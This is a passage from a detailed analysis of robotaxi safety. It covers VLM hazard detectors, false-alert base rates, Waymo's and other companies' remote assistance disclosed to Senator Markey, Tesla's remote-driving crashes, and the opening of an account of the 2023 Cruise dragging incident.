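Ronecker and colleagues reused the simulated anomalies from the 2024 study to test a detector that compared individual objects instead of whole scenes. It detected 44% of anomalies, but only 17% of the stop signs on billboards, and had a 17% false-alarm rate. GPT-4o, tested for comparison, detected 33% of anomalies with a 3% false-alarm rate. These results are much weaker than those from 2024. The stricter way of setting the threshold may explain part of the drop, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

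The best published figures come from real photographs. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small vision-language model on several thousand images from CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, and tested it on 1,020 others, half of them anomalous. Training raised the share of anomalies the model detected from 48% to 91%, and the trained model took 0.08 seconds per image. General models were far slower. In a simpler test, for example, GPT-5 detected 77% of anomalies and took 28.7 seconds per image.

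This result probably overstates how well the model would work on the road. The training and test images came from the same collection, and a Google model generated the initial labels, which two people then reviewed. Still images also leave out motion, so the model can't detect whether a car is about to pull out.

Detection is harder in video. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Runwal, Gajare and colleagues tested a vision-language model on clips made for the British hazard perception test for learner drivers. The model detected 51 of 66 hazards but also flagged 84 of 180 normal video segments. A more compressed version ran slightly faster but detected only 7 of the 66 hazards.

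Runwal and colleagues aim for 90% detection and say the model must not be the only safety layer until it reaches that rate. They also claim to have met their goal that at least 80% of alerts be correct, but that result comes from still photographs, 79% of which showed damaged roads. On video, only 38% of alerts were correct.

In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers then tried checking the car's action against the scene. A model receives 2.5 seconds of video, ending before the outcome, and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compares this prediction with what the car did. For example, it raises an alert if the car brakes for a picture of a stop sign, but not if the car continues past it.

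This method detected 77% of the wrong actions, compared with 54% for a model that judged the video in one step, though another AI model had generated all the clips. In a variant of the test, the method detected 65 of 70 needless reactions. It detected only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as driving over a charged fire hose, where a missed alert would matter most.

| Test | Material | Anomalies detected | False-alarm rate | Time per decision |
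|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusnicki and colleagues | Real photographs | 91% | About 3% | 0.08 s |
| Runwal and colleagues | Hazard-test video | 77% | 47% | 0.485 s |
| Adejumo and colleagues | Generated video | 77% | 12% | 46.9 s |

The 3% follows from the study's other figures, and the 46.9 seconds is the median in the variant test, run on a data-centre processor. That is too slow to warn a moving car, though the method could be used to review recordings. The error rates can't be used to rank the detectors because each test used different scenes and its own definition of an anomaly.

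Advani and colleagues asked whether an unfamiliar scene means the driving software is about to fail. They tested a planner called VAD on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving. They counted a failure when the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or led to a collision that the human's path avoided. VAD failed in 31% of 5,119 frames.

Each monitor's score is the chance that it rates a random failure above a random success, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Scene novelty scored only 0.50 to 0.53. A monitor trained to predict failures from the planner's internal features scored 0.84. One that used only the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path scored 0.90. Adding the internal features did not improve that score, so a monitor for this planner could do well without access to them.

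Novelty was more useful for a second program, which maps lanes, and scored up to 0.73 there. The planner result is also limited because the planner never controlled a car, and a path that differs from a human's may still be safe. The internal features and the outside information each scored only about 0.70 at predicting whether the planned path would come within a metre of another road user.

### Why most alerts would be false

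Even a detector much better than those in the table would produce mostly false alerts, because real hazards are so rare. The figures below are assumptions for a large robotaxi fleet, not measurements.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Distance driven | 4 million miles a week |
| Checks | 1 per mile |
| Real hazards | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Detection rate | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% |

The fleet meets 40 real hazards a week, and the detector raises an alert for 38 of them. It also raises a false alert in 0.1% of nearly 4 million normal checks, or about 4,000 times, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. If hazards were ten times as common, about one alert in 12 would be real.

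At the error rates Brusnicki's team measured on photographs, the same fleet would get about 36 true alerts and 120,000 false ones. In the team's test, 97% of alerts were correct because half of the photographs were anomalous.

The effect of 4,000 false alerts a week depends on what each one triggers. In a fleet the size of Waymo's, that is about one per car each week. If a remote agent needed 30 seconds to dismiss each alert, dismissing them all would take about 33 hours a week. But agents who see more than a hundred false alerts for every real one may start dismissing alerts too quickly. If every alert made a car stop, the fleet would make 4,000 needless stops in traffic each week. False alerts can also arrive in bursts, since one event may make a whole city look unfamiliar, as the San Francisco power cut did.

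One check per mile is also a generous assumption. At 20 miles per hour, a detector that runs ten times a second makes 1,800 checks per mile. Keeping the total at 4,000 false alerts would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 1.8 million checks. Runwal and colleagues suggest waiting for several positive results in a row before acting. This removes brief errors, but it delays real alerts and doesn't prevent false alerts caused by a mural that stays in view for ten seconds.

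Adding a second stage helps more. Suppose a slow model checks the fast detector's alerts, with the error rates GPT-4 showed in the air-taxi test and mistakes unrelated to the fast detector's. It would cut the 4,000 false alerts to about 400 and keep 34 of the 38 real ones, so about one alert in 13 would be real. The two stages together would miss six hazards, four more than the fast detector alone.

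Robotaxi companies generally do not publish which learned detectors they run, if any, or their thresholds and error rates, so outsiders can't repeat this calculation with real figures.

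## Waymo's remote assistance, in which the car asks and a person advises

Most public detail about Waymo's remote assistance comes from Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry. He wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026, and two of them, Aurora and Waymo, answered on 17 February. Aurora replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Waymo's reply, a ten-page letter from its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, is the most detailed of the seven. Waymo was also defending itself in the letter, which it wrote soon after telling a Senate hearing that some of its agents work in the Philippines.

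### What prompts a request

The driving system starts the exchange by sending an assistance request when it encounters an ambiguous situation. According to McNamara, agents do not watch a car or a group of cars in case something goes wrong. The system may send a request even when it could confidently proceed without an answer. For example, Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, but they may still request an agent's confirmation that it is safe to go, as Waymo told California's utilities commission. Other requests have little to do with driving, such as those to check whether a car is occupied or needs cleaning.

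McNamara also wrote that the car resolves "a vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. A count of requests would therefore overstate how much the cars depend on people. A better measure would be the share of requests in which a person's answer changed what the car did. The senator also asked for this figure, but Waymo withheld it as a trade secret.

Each precautionary request can also take up an agent's time. This may not matter on an ordinary day, but during the San Francisco power cut many cars sent requests at once and the agents fell behind.

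### From the request to an answer

Waymo's software sends each request to an available agent certified for that type of task. An agent's account gives access only to the tools the certification covers, so someone certified only for cleanliness checks could not propose a path. Once the car proceeds, the agent returns to a shared pool and may next help a different car.

With a shared pool, agents don't have to follow dozens of cars, but they join each scene without having seen what led up to it. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, considers this a serious limit. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), he estimates that a person called in to a chaotic scene may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it. Waymo says that its cars get an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average. Both can be true if most questions are narrow and the car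 is stopped or moving slowly, but an agent who has only a few seconds can't be the main defence against a sudden danger. McNamara agrees, writing that the requests are not meant to help avoid collisions, which is the driving system's job.

Besides answering questions, marking closed lanes and proposing paths, agents can permit a car to do something it normally avoids. In an example from Waymo, a car is blocking a truck on a narrow street. Waymo's cars usually stay out of private driveways, but an agent's guidance lets this one use a driveway to make room for the truck to pass.

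### How the car checks the advice

McNamara wrote that the driving system is built to refuse unsafe paths, and that Waymo tests this in every software release. His example is a video in which an agent proposes a path and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. When the road clears, the car reverses to make space, the agent proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so.

This check is convincing for obstacles, because the car can detect a cyclist whatever the agent has proposed. It is weaker when the car asks what something means. If the software can't determine whether a light is green, the car has little to compare the agent's answer with. It can still look out for crossing traffic, but it may not be able to detect a wrong answer.

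In January 2024, a Waymo car went through a red light after a wrong command from a remote agent, according to Koopman in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*. A moped rider, presumably reacting to the car, lost control and fell. The moped did not hit the car, and no injuries were reported. The car in Austin that received a wrong answer about a school bus also acted on the mistake instead of rejecting it.

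### How long an answer takes

Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These figures exclude the time needed to assign the request and for the agent to look at the scene and respond.

A car at 30 miles per hour travels 2.0 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. If the whole exchange took five seconds, the car would travel 67 metres. The agent's thinking time and the car's ability to slow down or stop while it waits therefore matter much more than the agent's location.

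The senator had also asked for worst-case figures, but Waymo gave only medians. A connection with a typical delay of 250 milliseconds could still occasionally freeze for several seconds, leaving an agent looking at an outdated scene.

### Collisions, freeways and lost connections

Waymo's most experienced agents form its Event Response Team, and all of them work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing.

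Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, which is less than its median latency for ordinary assistance, perhaps because an alert carries much less data than live video. The alert prompts a person to confirm that a collision has happened, but the car is supposed to pull over either way. McNamara's letter does not explain how the car makes sure that nobody is trapped underneath before it moves. In 2023, a Cruise car pulled over without detecting that a person was trapped underneath it.

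The team also has a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. This is the closest Waymo comes to remote driving, though it is far more limited than what Tesla does. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. KPBS reported that Waymo took its cars off all American freeways in November, so it has less need of the tool for now.

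Agents have instructions to escalate if latency gets too high. A car that can't keep a stable connection should find a safe place and pull over, and Waymo says the car can keep driving safely until it finds one. Waymo has four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and if one goes down, software moves its work to another. This protects against a fire or power cut at one centre, but it would not help if the mobile network failed in the city where the cars are driving.

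### How much help 70 people can give

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public version of its answer to the senator, reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, including the Event Response Team. The fleet then had about 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each agent on duty. About half the agents were in the United States.

These numbers put an upper limit on how often the cars could get help. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles per agent hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, agents who never paused could give at most one answer every 2.8 miles. The real rate must be lower, because agents also wait for requests and do other work. The figures rule out constant remote help but don't show whether help is frequent or very rare.

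By November 2026 the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars, and weekly trips had risen from 400,000 to more than half a million. No newer count of agents appears to be public. If 70 agents were still on duty, each would serve about 64 cars. Keeping the February ratio would take about 105 agents.

McNamara expected staffing to grow more slowly than mileage because software improvements have reduced requests per mile. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it without the request rate, and expansion into new cities may raise that rate again.

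### Hiring, shifts and mistakes

Applicants for remote assistance jobs need at least five years of clean driving history. They must also pass a criminal background check, a drug test, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Waymo employs its agents in the Philippines through outside vendors. These agents need a local driving licence and upper-intermediate English, and Waymo trains them in American road rules. Every three months, 45% of agents take a random drug and alcohol test. If each selection is independent, about 9% of agents would go a whole year without one.

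A typical shift lasts nine hours, for example from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Tired agents can log out, and the software then stops sending them requests. Waymo scores agents on correctness and speed. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must retrain before returning to live work.

These rules could conflict with each other. Scoring agents on speed may encourage quick answers to questions that need more thought, and penalizing every mistake may discourage agents from reporting their own. Aurora's reporting policy seems better as written, because it promises not to retaliate against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns. Neither company has published error rates that would show which approach works better.

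### How the other companies compare

The table compares Waymo with the five other companies whose agents only advise the vehicle, so it excludes Tesla. It combines the companies' letters with latency figures that some of them later gave to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | What agents may do | One-way latency | Shifts and breaks | If the connection or agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
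| Waymo | Answer questions, mark lanes, propose paths | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | About 9 hours; agents can log out for breaks | Car finds a safe place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess a scene, suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | Hours not given; regular breaks and lunch | Car can pull over without help |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Not given | 12 hours, 3 or 4 days in a row; lunch and other breaks | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
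| May Mobility | Approve the car's proposals or suggest others | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 8¼ hours, including 80 minutes of breaks | Withheld |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path, direct it to a safe stop | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not given | Car makes a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | Not given | Car comes to a safe state |

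The latency figures in the table include both medians and worst cases, which can't be compared, so they don't show that Zoox's connection is slower than Waymo's.

The working hours differ more clearly. May Mobility's agents take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's agents work 12-hour day or night shifts. This is partly because Aurora supports trucks around the clock, while most of May's agents work during the day. A long night shift seems riskier for a job that requires sudden concentration, but Aurora trains its agents to manage fatigue and gives them time off for it.

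Zoox has the clearest plan for a rush of requests. It tracks how busy its agents are in real time and can call in more staff, move work to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available. In its letter, Waymo mentions moving work and adding agents, but not taking cars out of service. Reducing the fleet early would limit new requests, though it would not help cars already stuck.

In a rare disclosure of what its agents do, Motional reported that about 90% of their interactions in 2022 involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by 2026. This suggests that the software got better at avoiding such obstacles. It does not show that the cars needed less help overall, because the total number of requests could have risen while this share fell.

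The senator also asked each company to list crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had none, though its cars typically still have a human supervisor on board. Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential. Aurora repeated that its agents do not operate the trucks, which doesn't answer the question, since bad advice can also contribute to a crash. Zoox pointed to its federal crash reports.

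### What the senator's office concluded

The office's main complaint was that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents step in. Waymo argued that the figure would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. May Mobility argued that comparisons could mislead because companies count these events differently. May Mobility's objection has some merit, but a regulator could address it by setting a common definition.

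Koopman has a better objection to relying on this number, which is that a company under pressure to reduce help requests may build cars that make too few. A car that doesn't request help when it needs it is more dangerous than one that requests it too often. A useful disclosure would therefore also cover wrong answers and cases where a car should have requested help but didn't.

The office also found that Waymo was the only company with agents overseas, and the only one where a large share of agents had no American driving licence. Motional exempts a few people who can't get a licence because of a disability. The office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute, because road rules differ. Waymo's training in local rules may teach the same material, and an American licence would not by itself prove that an agent from Michigan knows Texas traffic law. A better test is whether agents give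 correct answers in the cities they serve, but Waymo has published no results that would show this.

The office and Waymo disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo says the network route matters much more than physical distance, and notes that its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. The office replies that Waymo's own figures show a slower connection from the Philippines. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a straight cable from California to the Philippines, some 11,000 kilometres, would add about 55 milliseconds. Distance alone would then explain roughly half of the 100-millisecond gap, and indirect routes and equipment could explain the rest.

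The office calls the spread of latency figures a serious risk, although it found no agreed limit for remote assistance. An international standard, ISO (2025), sets requirements for latency and the resulting position error, but only for remote support of low-speed automated vehicles. At 20 miles per hour, a 250-millisecond delay puts a vehicle 2.2 metres beyond where the agent sees it. A similar rule for robotaxis would at least tie the acceptable delay to the vehicle's speed.

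Every company promised that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin school-bus case cast doubt on this. The case shows that the companies worded the promise too strongly, though one case can't establish how often vehicles fail to reject such advice.

### Is the person who answers a driver?

Koopman argues that some of these agents are drivers as far as responsibility is concerned. His example is an imaginary trolley that steers itself along a fixed route, so the operator only has to obey the traffic lights.

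At first, the operator sits on board a trolley and works the pedals. If the operator accelerates through a red light and hits someone, the operator is responsible. Koopman then changes the job step by step. The operator moves to a remote centre with a video feed, and "stop" and "go" buttons replace the pedals. Software takes over the routine decisions while the operator watches. Later the software becomes so reliable that nobody needs to watch, and it contacts an operator only when it can't tell whether a light is red or green. A machine-learning system then treats the operator's answer as one input among many, but in practice the trolley always moves when the operator presses "go". Finally, the company renames the operator a "remote assistant" and changes nothing else.

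Koopman sees no step at which the person stops being responsible for running a red light, and the new job title can't remove that responsibility. Waymo says that its agents do not "directly" control the car, but he thinks that word obscures how reliably an agent's answer can make the car move.

At least one of the small steps in this argument is a real change, however. Once the operator stops watching the trolley, they can no longer be expected to notice danger without a request. Koopman suggested in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2 while it waits for help. That is hard to accept, because a person at Level 2 supervises all the driving, while a Waymo agent answers one question.

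Koopman's later account, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, is more precise. *Human Roles* separates a "supervisor", who must notice problems and step in, from a "decider", who answers when the system asks. A decider is responsible only for taking reasonable care over the answer. Koopman adds that there would be no reason to ask if the answer could never change what the car does. This narrower claim fits the red-light case well and does not depend on agents secretly steering the cars.

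Waymo replies that its agents give "advice, not control". They respond to specific requests, usually for a few seconds, and the driving system decides whether to use their advice. McNamara, a former naval aviator, rejects even a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because dispatchers monitor a flight from start to finish. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that largely accepts Waymo's description, compares the agents to air traffic controllers instead. That comparison supports Koopman as much as Waymo, because a controller never touches an aircraft's controls but is still responsible for clearing it to land on an occupied runway.

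Waymo is right about the engineering terms, since J3016 classes this work as remote assistance. Koopman replies that J3016 does not deal with safety and was not meant to settle who owes a legal duty to other road users. The label matters most in law. He argues that in the United States, people injured by a machine have to bring a product liability case, which costs more and is harder to win than a negligence suit against a careless person. An interviewee in Yoshida's *Robotaxi’s Million Dollar Question* explains that if the law treated the agent as the driver, traffic offences could apply to that person and the employer could be liable for the mistake. Koopman, who is not a lawyer, does not want companies to shift all the blame onto badly placed agents. He wants the company to be responsible for their mistakes, without the victim having to prove whether a person or a program was at fault.

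### What the 2025 audit checked

Waymo's main outside evidence is an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. Waymo (2025) said that the auditors reviewed how agents are trained and how the programme works in practice, and spent several days observing operations on site. According to McNamara's letter, they also covered cybersecurity and examined whether the agents' work counted as assistance or as remote driving. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the industry's guide to remote assistance.

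That guide is SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). Its 25 pages describe what remote assistance is, how a company might set it up, what might trigger a request and what training to consider. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of companies that develop automated vehicles, wrote it, and Aurora says it led the effort to define the terms. TÜV SÜD was therefore an outside examiner using a guide written by the industry.

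Waymo's account of the audit gives no error rate for agents, no response times and no count of how often cars rejected bad advice. It also mentions no test of what happens when hundreds of cars request help at once, which became a problem in San Francisco the following month. The auditors may have looked at some of this, but neither company appears to have published the full audit report. The letter describes a visit to one of the four facilities without naming it.

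The audit also can't settle the dispute about drivers, because the guide assumes that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions". An auditor can use the guide to confirm that agents do not steer or brake, but not to find out whether a wrong answer about a traffic light is a safety matter. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman called the guide "useful and timely" and said that it left the vehicle fully responsible for safe operation. But by 2026, after the red-light and school-bus cases, he strongly disagreed with any reading of it in which agents have no role in safety, as he wrote in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*.

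The consortium's newer guide, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), deals more directly with whether agents are likely to answer correctly. But it came out nine months after Waymo announced the audit, so TÜV SÜD could not have used it.

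## Tesla's remote driving and the crashes under it

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose remote agents can drive a car on public roads. It has run robotaxis in Austin since June 2025, at first with a safety monitor in each car. It began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. Tesla set out its rules for remote driving in its reply to Senator Markey of 26 March 2026, signed by Karen Steakley, a public policy director.

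### From advice to direct control

A Tesla agent connects to a car when the driving system or a passenger requests help. Agents watch a queue of requests, and software assigns each agent to a car, so they can't connect to one whenever they like. They can talk to passengers over a two-way audio link.

If the car needs help, the agent can give it advice or change its path. The agent can also send single commands, including a "nudge" (a short, slow move forwards or backwards), a system reboot, a new destination or waypoint, and locking or unlocking the doors. The agent should take direct control only after every other available action has failed. Steakley did not specify an order for the earlier steps.

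An agent can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, the rule is that direct control can begin only from a standstill.

Tesla also lists several safeguards:

- The agent must log in with a hardware security device before connecting to any car.
- Tesla verifies the quality of the connection.
- Tesla confirms that the car's systems are healthy before the car accepts a command.
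- Software limits speed and acceleration, and may block some functions depending on the car's situation.

Nothing on this list concerns what is in front of the car. Tesla gives the list as examples, so the car may also check for obstacles while an agent drives, but any such check has failed to prevent several collisions with fixed objects. In remote assistance, the driving system can refuse an unsafe path, which is the main safety difference between the two methods.

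The connection can also worsen after passing the check. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels about 9 metres during a two-second freeze unless it brakes by itself. The senator asked each company what it plans to do if the connection fails or degrades, but Tesla did not answer that question.

Tesla's agents must have held an American driving licence for at least three years. They train in a classroom and behind the wheel, practise on simulated cases, and need a team leader's approval before they handle live requests. A shift typically includes 7.5 hours of active work. Tesla audits a selection of remote sessions every week but has not published the results.

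### Five crashes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports from companies that run driving systems. By late November 2026, its data included five crashes of Teslas under remote control, according to Motorhead.

| Date | Place | Speed | What the car hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | 8 mph | Metal fence |
| January 2026 | Austin | 9 mph | Construction barricade |
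| May 2026 | Houston | 2 mph | Tree stump |
| August 2026 | Dallas | About 0.4 mph | Parked SUV |
| August 2026 | Austin | About 1 mph | Dumpster |

In the July 2025 crash, the driving system would not move the car forward, and the safety monitor asked for help. The remote agent took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove up a kerb into the fence, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). No passengers were on board, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported.

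The fence crash may have injured someone. An earlier list in Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* includes a July 2025 collision with a fixed object that caused a minor injury. This is probably the same crash, but the list does not mention a fence or a remote agent.

The January crash also began when a safety monitor asked for help, this time with navigation. According to NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), the agent took over while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and hit the barricade, scraping the front-left fender and tyre. The car had no passengers and did not need towing.

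In Houston, the car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. While Tesla was helping it remotely, it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden stump, according to NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026). The car was empty, and Tesla reported only property damage.

UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes the two August crashes. In Dallas, a car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. An agent took control, drove forward and hit the SUV. In Austin, an agent hit a dumpster while steering a car through an alley between the dumpster and a utility pole. Neither car had passengers, and Tesla reported only property damage.

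All five crashes happened below Tesla's 10 mph limit, so the limit reduced their force but didn't prevent them. The car that hit the barricade at 9 mph would have had about 95% less kinetic energy at 2 mph. The three later crashes were much slower than the first two. Tesla's agents may have become more cautious, but five crashes are too few to establish that.

### Why these crashes were hard to find

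Until May 2026, only Tesla and the regulator could read how these crashes happened, because Tesla had redacted the narrative in every report as confidential business information. Electrek found that no other company reporting driving-system crashes did this.

The coded fields in the crash reports do not reliably show when a remote operator was driving. In the January report, the field for the type of driver or operator contains "None", and the Houston report was the first in which Tesla marked the operator as remote. Motorhead found that two of the five reports did not identify a remote operator in that field, and that all five listed the driving system as "verified engaged". Anyone counting crashes from the coded data alone would therefore blame the driving system for crashes that happened while a person was in control.

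The Houston narrative is also unclear about whether the remote agent drove the car continuously or gave it a series of nudges. It describes the driving system as "being supported remotely" when the car entered the slope, then refers to an agent who "continued to recover the vehicle". The difference matters for prevention because a delay in steering is a problem mainly in continuous remote driving, while a poor view calls for better cameras in either case.

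Tesla did not answer the senator's question about crashes and near misses, which would have covered the first two of these. But according to NHTSA's record, Tesla submitted the public version of the January narrative in March 2026, the same month as its letter.

### Why there is no crash rate

Calculating a crash rate for remote driving requires the number of times agents took control or the distance they drove, and Tesla has published neither. Five crashes would be one in every ten attempts if agents had taken control 50 times, but one in a thousand if they had done so 5,000 times.

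Successful remote interventions don't produce crash reports, so Electrek's point that every intervention in those reports ended in a collision doesn't show how often interventions fail. Electrek also notes that Tesla had only three active cars in Houston, according to tracking data from June. One of them crashed under remote control about a month after the service began there. This suggests that interventions were not extremely rare, though one crash can't show how common they were.

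The available figures allow a rough comparison between remote driving and the driving system. Motorhead counts 24 crashes of driverless Teslas through September 2026, and three of the remote-control crashes fall in that period, or one in eight. Tesla claimed 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

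If remote driving were no more likely to cause a crash per mile than the driving system, agents would have driven about an eighth of that distance, or 389,000 miles. At their top speed of 10 miles per hour, this would have taken 38,900 hours, or about six people driving day and night for the whole period. Motorhead gives a lower mileage, nearly 2 million through September, but even that would have required about four people. Tesla says its agents take direct control only in rare cases. If so, a mile of remote driving is much more likely to end in a reported crash than a mile driven by the software.

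Tesla's agents take over in tight or confusing places where the software has already got stuck, while the software also drives the easy miles, so comparing the two doesn't show that the agents drive badly. It would be fairer to compare the agents with staff who travel to stuck cars and drive them out from behind the wheel, but Tesla has published no crash figures for those staff either.

For comparison, Motorhead also notes that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describe a remote agent driving. This is expected because neither company uses remote driving in its service. It does not show that their way of recovering stuck cars causes fewer crashes overall.

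### What a delay does to a remote driver

In remote driving, video takes time to reach the agent, and the agent's steering or braking command takes time to reach the car. If each delay is 150 milliseconds, the car responds 300 milliseconds later than it would with the same person on board.

The danger of a 300-millisecond delay, the senator's figure, depends on the car's speed and the space around it. The table shows how far a car travels in that time and how much this adds to its stopping distance, assuming the agent takes one second to react and the car brakes at 6 m/s².

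| Speed | Distance in 300 ms | Stopping distance without delay | Stopping distance with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.27 m | 1.0 m | 1.2 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 6.1 m | 7.5 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 28.4 m | 32.4 m |

At 2 miles per hour, the delay adds about the length of a shoe to the stopping distance. At 10 miles per hour, it adds more than a metre, enough to hit a barricade the agent would otherwise have stopped short of. At both speeds, the agent's own reaction time adds more distance than the connection does. If the delay is 300 milliseconds in each direction, the distances in the second column double.

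Tesla gave the senator no latency figures, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these cases is closest to its real operations.

Steering is more sensitive to delay than braking, because the agent has to keep correcting the car's path. Suppose the car is a distance *y* to one side of the line the agent wants to follow. In a simple model, the agent moves it back at a speed proportional to the error visible on the screen:

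d*y*/d*t* = −*k* · *y*(*t* − *D*)

Here *k* is how strongly the agent corrects, and *D* is the total delay, including the agent's reaction time. A person making small, continuous corrections can react faster than one who has to notice a hazard and brake, so 0.3 seconds is a reasonable assumption for reaction time when steering.

If *kD* is about 0.37 or less, the car returns smoothly to the line. Above that, the car overshoots because the agent is still correcting an error that no longer exists. Above about 1.57, each swing is wider than the last.

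An agent who corrects at *k* = 1 per second on a perfect connection has a *kD* of 0.3, and the car returns smoothly. With a 300-millisecond connection delay, *kD* rises to 0.6 and the car swings past the line. The swings die out, so the agent still has control, but an alley may be too narrow for them.

The agent can avoid overshooting by correcting half as strongly, which takes about twice as long. At 10 miles per hour, the car then needs about 7 metres to remove most of an error, compared with 1.5 metres at 2 miles per hour. Driving slowly therefore helps with steering as well as braking. Waymo's shoulder-clearing tool uses a fixed steering angle, which removes the need for continuous corrections.

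This model leaves out how a car turns and the skill of an experienced agent, who may learn to anticipate a steady delay. It does show why 300 milliseconds doesn't separate safe delays from dangerous ones. A shorter delay can cause trouble at speed in a narrow street, and a longer one may be harmless at walking pace in an empty car park.

### What the agent can't see or feel

Delay is a poor explanation for the slowest crashes. At 0.4 miles per hour, the Dallas car would have moved only 5 centimetres in 300 milliseconds, and the Austin car in the alley about 13. Unless the delay was far longer or the gap was very tight, the agents more likely misjudged how much room they had, or couldn't see the corner of the car that was about to hit something. The narratives don't include the camera angles or connection data that would settle this.

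A driver in the car can lean forward or turn around to judge a gap, but a remote agent depends on where the cameras point and on flat images, which make distance harder to judge. A wide-angle image covers more of the scene but makes nearby objects look farther away, while a narrow one may leave out the side of the car.

The agent also has no physical feel for the vehicle. Electrek lists this among the problems of remote driving, along with latency and limited awareness of the scene. Someone in the Houston car would have felt it tilt as it left the road and could have got out to check the grass before continuing, but might still have missed a hidden stump. In the fence crash, a person on board would have felt the wheels hit the kerb, though perhaps too late to stop.

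Cameras close to the bumpers, distance readings on the agent's screen, and automatic braking that stays on during remote driving would address these problems more directly than a faster connection, which would not solve them. Automatic braking would need careful design, because an agent sometimes has to drive very close to an object to free a car, and braking too early could leave the car stuck.

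### Is it better than waiting?

Tesla allows remote driving so that an agent can promptly move a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for Tesla's field staff or a first responder. This is a strong argument when the car is on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance, because moving it several minutes sooner matters more than avoiding a scraped fender.

The known crashes fit this reason less well. In the first two, a safety monitor was already in the car and could presumably have driven it, or at least checked the route from outside. The Houston car was on a dead-end residential road, where waiting would probably have caused a delay but not a safety risk. The Dallas car may have been blocking the concrete mixer, which would have made moving the car more urgent, but this isn't in the published account.

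Crash reports are also a biased sample of Tesla's remote driving, because they would not include a car that an agent quickly moved off a railway crossing. To judge whether remote driving is worth its risk, outsiders would need to know where each car was stuck, how long field staff would have taken to reach it, and whether the agent had already tried advice and a nudge.

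## The Cruise collision of October 2023 and the response after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its lane. The robotaxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The fullest account is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main part, which covers what Cruise told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash in an annex. Both worked for Cruise, and neither assessed the company's overall safety. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the annex is heavily redacted. The times and speeds come mostly from the car's own recordings, so they deserve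 more trust than Exponent's opinions about what was avoidable.

### The collision second by second

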